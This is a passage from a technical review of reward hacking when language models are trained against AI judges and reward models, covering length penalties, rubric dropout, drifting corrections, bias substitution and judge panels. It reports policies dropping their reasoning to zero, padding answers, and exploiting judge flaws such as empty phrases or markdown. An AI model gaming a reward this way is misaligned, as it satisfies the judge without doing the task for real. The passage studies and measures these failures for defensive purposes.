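The judge had to name a winner in every comparison, so a group's answers never all received the same score. This keeps every group useful for training, but it also makes the judge choose between equally good answers, and that choice tends to depend on style.

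GRPO normally magnifies such small differences. In the run that produced the starting policy, Raj and colleagues limited this effect by never dividing by a standard deviation below 0.05. In the earlier example with scores of 0.70 for plain prose and 0.72 for headings, this floor would reduce the advantages from −1 and +1 to about −0.2 and +0.2.

#### Three limits on hidden reasoning

The policy wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and the judge saw only the answer. Nothing in the judge's verdict directly limited how long the reasoning became, so Raj and colleagues added a separate length term to the reward. They tried three designs:

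| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| Bonus for the shortest reasoning | Average reasoning fell from 6,020 characters to zero |
| Target length, with a penalty on either side | Reasoning fell by 60%, and AIME accuracy by more than 25 points |
| Penalty only above a generous budget | Raj and colleagues kept this design and report that quality held up |

Under the bonus, the judge's scores improved even as the reasoning vanished, so the problem didn't show in the reward. Cutting a sentence of reasoning was easy and always earned more, while thinking longer had an uncertain benefit that appeared only in some answers. The design that worked gives the policy no incentive to change its length within the budget. The critic's threshold likewise gives it no incentive to change above the cut-off.

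None of these designs limited the length of the visible answers, which became wordier. On tasks that ask for a short phrase from a passage, the policy used to give only the phrase, but after training it put the phrase in a full sentence, typically adding 9 to 17 tokens. Its scores fell by 24 to 38 points on F1, a measure of word overlap that penalizes extra words. If the right answer has three words and the policy adds twelve more, F1 falls from 100 to 33 even though the answer is still there.

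The judge may have been right to prefer full sentences, which suit most open-ended questions. The policy learned to write them on those questions, then also used them on a task that calls for something else. RM-Bench's hard questions test whether style can outweigh substance, not how a style spreads to other tasks, so a good score there did not predict this. Training against the judge also brought gains, including 13.2 points on a programming benchmark and 8.8 on a test of general knowledge.

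Raj and colleagues repaired much of the damage afterwards by training the policy to match the word probabilities of an earlier version. This recovered 81% of the loss across six benchmarks and kept about three quarters of the gains in code and mathematics. The training prompts contained only mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so the repair did not depend on examples of the damaged tasks, though it did require an earlier version that behaved as desired.

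### Dropping rubric items at random

A rubric offers another way to intervene, because its score combines many separate verdicts. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random share of the criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. The reward becomes

$$\tilde r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j m_j\, w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j m_j\, w_j}$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if the step keeps criterion $j$ and 0 if it drops it, and the other symbols are as in the earlier rubric formula. All answers to a prompt face the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method adds no cost.

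Suppose a training step drops three of the seven criteria for the bicarbonate question, the ones that require an answer to show the steps, use the patient's data, and interpret the base deficit. The answers that scored 0.68 and 0.94 on the full rubric now both score 1, so on that step the longer one gains nothing from its extra material. A later step may restore those criteria. Dropping criteria this way is meant to keep a policy from relying on a trick that satisfies only one of them, since that criterion will repeatedly be missing.

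Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with gpt-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided the gold-standard score by grading answers to separate medical and science questions. Without dropout, the largest model's gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising. The table shows average gold scores late in training, over steps 400 to 600.

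| Policy and questions | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On science questions, the 8B policy's gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peaks were similar, so a developer who could identify the peak and stop training there would gain little from dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained at each step.

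Most of these figures come from single runs. Yang and colleagues repeated only one, training the 4B medical policy twice with half the criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2, the figure in the table, and the other scored 23.1, no better than training without dropout. The larger gains on science questions are more convincing because they appear at all three model sizes and both dropout rates.

The researchers' own analysis suggests a limit to what dropout can do. If each criterion survives with probability $1 - f$, then before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantage of an answer is

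$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde u_i] = (1 - f)\, u_i$$

where $u_i$ is its advantage under the full rubric. Dropout therefore shrinks every advantage in the same proportion and adds noise, most of all to answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. If a judge is too generous to long answers on every criterion, any subset of the rubric contains the same bias, and dropout leaves the policy with the same reason to write more.

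Overlapping criteria also weaken the method. If two criteria cover nearly the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped them together, which removes the shared requirement half the time. This raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8 again comes from the 4B medical policy, where ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher in the other pair of runs.

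### Corrections fitted on old answers

Huang, Qiu and colleagues tested their correction on RewardBench by fitting it to the same 5,970 answers that they then rescored. In their training experiments, the policy's answers were also fixed before DPO began, so the correction matched the answers in both cases. In reinforcement learning, the policy responds to the corrected reward by writing different answers, and the correction becomes outdated. The medical answers that Mahmoud and colleagues studied nearly tripled in length, so a correction fitted before training would have been based on few answers as long as the final ones.

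Li, Li and colleagues measured this drift after fitting their correction and cut-off once, before training. At the start, the share of answers that the critic's reward passed was 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points higher than the share that were right. By step 300, the gap had grown to 4.5 to 5.4 points. The critic still ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as before, but the best cut-off had moved. Using the checking program's verdict instead for a random half of the answers kept the gap among the other half to 2.6 points.

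Even a change in the length limit can mean the correction has to be estimated again. When the researchers lowered the limit from 5,120 to 4,096 tokens and re-estimated the correction, they had to multiply it by 1.7 before short and long answers with the same outcome received similar scores.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, had this problem at a much larger scale while training its M1 model, which has 456 billion weights. For open-ended tasks, an AI judge compared each answer with a reference answer and returned −1, 0 or 1. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), such judges preferred longer outputs regardless of reasoning quality. The team trained the judges on answers of more varied length and quality, added examples meant to expose their weaknesses, and refined their architecture. These measures, along with offline tests, frequently failed to prevent length bias once M1's training began.

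The team therefore monitored length during training and recalibrated the judge immediately when answers grew longer without any gain in task success or depth of reasoning. It also reshaped, clipped and normalized the rewards to make them less sensitive to extreme values. *MiniMax-M1* doesn't report how often the team recalibrated or how well these measures worked, so this is one developer's experience rather than a measured result, though it is consistent with the drift in the critic's reward.

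Refitting on current answers doesn't show whether the added length is useful. If a policy has learned to include missing warnings, its longer answers deserve their higher scores, but a new fit based on average scores would treat that improvement as bias. MiniMax's approach depends on measuring task success separately from the judge, which is hardest on the open-ended tasks that need a judge. A length monitor would also miss a policy that had switched from adding words to another trait, such as overconfident wording.

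## Why pressure moves to other traits, and why more judges may not help

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of switch after they penalized length. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps on general instructions. The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model rather than an AI judge that follows a prompt, and they subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens. They ran four random seeds for each λ value (0, 4 and 8).

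### Shorter, surer and less accurate

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

TriviaQA asks factual questions that the model must answer in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. The third measure is the probability that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence is uninformative. Training without the penalty did not change stated confidence, its link to correctness, or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the changes seen when it was used.

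"Overconfident" here mostly reflects a fall in accuracy. If the confidence and accuracy figures describe the same questions, the gap between them grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and the fall in accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 points.

It is less clear how the penalty did this. Hedges add words, so a length penalty encourages a policy to drop them even if the reward model's scores don't depend on confidence. The reward model may also have scored unhedged answers higher, which is the explanation Lamparth and colleagues favour. Their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, and neither accounts for why the policy got more trivia questions wrong. A length penalty doesn't always do this kind of damage. The one Liu, Harrington and colleagues used did not lower their medical policy's HealthBench score, although that score alone can't show whether the shorter answers were also more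 confident.

### Two correlated traits

The bell-curve model from the theory section shows when removing one bias strengthens another. Suppose the score rises by $a$ for each standard deviation of length and by $b$ for each standard deviation of confidence, and the two traits have a correlation of ρ in the reference policy's answers. At the optimum, the averages have moved by

$$\text{length: } \frac{a + \rho b}{\beta}, \qquad \text{confidence: } \frac{b + \rho a}{\beta}$$

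A perfect length correction sets $a$ to zero and does not change $b$. The table shows the results, in standard deviations from the reference policy's average, when $a$, $b$ and β all start at 0.02.

| Correlation ρ | Length before | Length after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| 0 | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| +0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 |

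Correcting one bias moves pressure to another trait only if the two traits trade off against each other. When shorter answers tend to sound surer, the reward for length limits confidence, so removing it doubles the drift towards confidence. When the traits are unrelated, the correction fixes length but doesn't change the drift towards confidence. When longer answers tend to sound surer, the correction reduces both biases.

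GRPO adds a second way for pressure to move between traits, even unrelated ones. Suppose the scores in a group vary because of length, quality and confidence, with standard deviations of 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02. The combined standard deviation is 0.096, but removing the length part lowers it to 0.054. Because GRPO divides by the combined standard deviation, the advantage of an answer that is one standard deviation more confident than average rises from 0.21 to 0.37.

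Real answers show such trade-offs. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty should therefore favour taking the poster's side. Yet in the GRPO experiment, the penalty did not significantly change how often the policy gave in to users on a sycophancy test. A correlation between two traits therefore makes substitution possible but doesn't guarantee it.

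### Six outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues compare the policy trained on the original reward with the one trained on the corrected reward. They classify each correction by what happened to true quality and to the unwanted traits it did not target.

| True quality | Other unwanted traits stay the same | Another unwanted trait changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
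| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length penalty in their experiment counts as harmful substitution, because confidence rose and accuracy fell.

Overcorrection has two possible causes. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker version would help. Or the trait may indicate real quality, as length does when an answer is longer because it shows worked steps, in which case even a mild correction removes something useful. A developer can tell which cause applies by trying the correction at several lower strengths and checking whether any of them improves quality.

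The right-hand column is broader than the word "substitution" suggests, because it includes changes in either direction. In the last row of the earlier example, the correction reduced confidence as well as length. If quality stayed the same, that would count as neutral substitution, though most developers would be pleased with it. The definition also misses some real cases, because a trait counts as unwanted only if it has no bearing on quality once the other measured traits are known. Length usually has some bearing on it, so a correction for flattery that made answers much longer might not count as substitution.

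### What a fixed set of answers cannot show

Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of answers, for example by checking how often the corrected reward picks the better of two. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set, or combination of such scores, can distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

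The proof keeps the answers, the reward, the correction and the definition of quality the same, and changes only the reference policy. No score on the fixed answers depends on the reference policy, so every score stays the same. But training starts from that policy, and its habits determine what else changes when the reward for length disappears. In the bell-curve model, let $\rho_c$ be the correlation of length with confidence in the reference policy's answers and $\rho_q$ its correlation with quality. Removing the length bonus changes average confidence by $-\rho_c\, a/\beta$ and average quality by $-\rho_q\, a/\beta$. With $a$ equal to β, four reference policies give four outcomes:

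| $\rho_c$ | $\rho_q$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

This theorem only rules out certifying a correction on answers that don't come from the policy about to be trained, which is how reward-model benchmarks normally work. Developers know which policy they are about to train, so they can sample its answers and measure both correlations. In the bell-curve model, that would be enough to predict all four outcomes. In practice it wouldn't be, because training can produce answers that the reference policy almost never writes, such as the two-word responses that Zhao and colleagues found.

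Tests based only on rankings also miss changes in the spread of the scores, which act like a change in β. A correction usually changes that spread, so it can strengthen or weaken the optimization even if the corrected scores rank every pair correctly.

The outcome can also depend on which answers the developer used to fit the correction. Lamparth and colleagues simulated annotators whose scores depended on an unwanted trait and on its square. They fitted the same kind of correction to two sets of answers that differed only in the trait's average level. One correction raised true quality by 0.14 and the other lowered it by 0.10, even though the reward and the reference policy were the same. The numbers are artificial, but a length correction fitted before training could fail similarly once answers get longer.

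### Measuring the trained policy

The same paper proves that a different test is sufficient. In this test, a developer optimizes one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected one, then compares their answers for true quality and for every unwanted trait. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, since these quantities define the six outcomes. The hard parts are measuring true quality and knowing which traits to list. A developer who tracks only length, confidence and sycophancy can rule out substitution among those three, but would miss a policy that started to praise its own answers.

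Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-n selection or a short training run with at least two reference policies of different origin, and reporting all three traits alongside correctness. They count a trait as changed only if the change exceeds its margin of error. Four runs per setting may still be too few to detect a small rise in sycophancy. And a developer who checks three unrelated traits at the usual 5% level has a 14% chance of seeing a change in at least one when none has changed.

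### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing such biases, and none reported enough to establish success by their definition. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the survey's own re-evaluation. Twelve showed that an optimized policy improved but did not report a stated set of other traits. The remaining thirteen did not measure the quality of an optimized policy. None of the 30 measured confidence in an optimized policy's answers, even though a length penalty is especially likely to affect it.

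The corrections in the twelve papers with better policies may have succeeded despite the missing evidence. A correction that also introduces a new trait may still be worth making if that trait is mild.

The re-evaluation gives more direct evidence. Lamparth and colleagues applied the length calibration of Huang, Qiu and colleagues to five reward models and used the corrected scores for best-of-n selection. On AlpacaEval's prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all the prompts were pooled. But best-of-n selection and GRPO compare only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On grade-school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers.

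The effect on quality was mixed. AlpacaEval's length-adjusted win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points in one case. Another correction, which removes a trait from the reward with a simple linear probe, did better and still improved quality with four of the five reward models. Three of its inventors, Fein, Lamparth and Kochenderfer, also wrote *Reward Bias Substitution*.

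### Why averaging judges can help

If correcting biases one at a time leaves others in place, a developer might instead combine several judges and hope that their biases cancel out. *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) concludes that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it.

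Voting works very well when judges make unrelated mistakes. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. Averaged scores improve in the same way. Suppose each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' errors have a correlation of φ. The variance of the average error of $k$ judges is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)\,\varphi\right]$$

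Independent judges would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$ with $n$ of them, so the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

independent judges. With φ at 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2 and a hundred are worth 2.5. No number of judges can be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6, because averaging removes only the part of the error that they don't share.

### Nine judges and two votes

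The value of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, MNLI, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A judge's answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. SNLI is a similar test. In AlphaNLI, the judges chose which of two hypotheses better explained a situation, and in RewardBench they chose the better of two answers. Each test used 1,000 items.

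| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column accounts for each judge's error rates and, roughly, for how hard each item is. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time.

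Some of this shared error was in one direction. In about half of the cases where every judge was wrong, the judges saw a contradiction that people did not, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the right answers.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 across companies, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, except for one unstable method that closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

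Many of the MNLI items are ambiguous, so a panel that disagrees with a small human majority may not be wrong. But the number of effective votes was no higher on RewardBench, which has fixed right answers, so ambiguity can't be the main explanation. A larger limitation for training is that error correlation doesn't show what the judges have in common. They might all prefer long answers, or they might all fail on the same hard questions in ways no policy could exploit.

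### Where juries did better

The best single judge is also a demanding baseline, because a developer needs the right answers to know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, 4.5 points below the panel. The choice of baseline helps explain why Verga and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2024. Kohli reports that they measured panels against the average judge, and that their panels of smaller, varied models outperformed single large judges on six datasets.

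A method called CARE, which estimates the errors that judges share and adjusts for them, also improved on plain voting. Its developers report up to 25% less error. Gupta and Joshi add that it beat majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralized two of the empty responses that some judges accept. They also note that nobody had tested CARE, or the voting methods in Kohli's study, inside reinforcement learning.

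### Averages and majorities as rewards

Whether a panel would make a better reward probably depends on which flaw the policy might exploit. Soumik's audit of five judges gives a rough idea. The judges disagreed about padding, so their average preference for it is only +0.18, but most favoured markdown, averaging +0.53. Replacing Llama 3.3-70B with the whole panel would more than halve the reward for padding but increase the reward for markdown.

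Majority voting strengthens a bias that the judges share. If the five judges voted independently at their measured rates and none declared a tie, the majority would choose the markdown version about 92% of the time, a preference of +0.85, which is higher than any single judge's. Independent voting makes a panel more accurate when its members are usually right, but it also makes the panel more biased when they share a bias.

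A majority vote works better than an average against a flaw that only one judge has. Suppose one judge in a panel of three accepts an empty opening phrase and the other two reject it. If the reward is the average verdict, the phrase gets a third of a point. An honest attempt averages less than that on any question the policy gets right less than a third of the time, so the reward still favors the phrase on hard questions. Under a majority vote, the phrase gets nothing.

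Yue and Vance did train against a panel, using a five-judge vote, but it failed because most of the judges doubted the same right answers about former capitals. A more useful panel would need judges whose errors differ more. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation between judges' errors to 0.20 would raise a nine-judge panel from 2.2 effective votes to 3.5, but leaves open whether different model designs, specialist training or adding people to the panel could achieve that.
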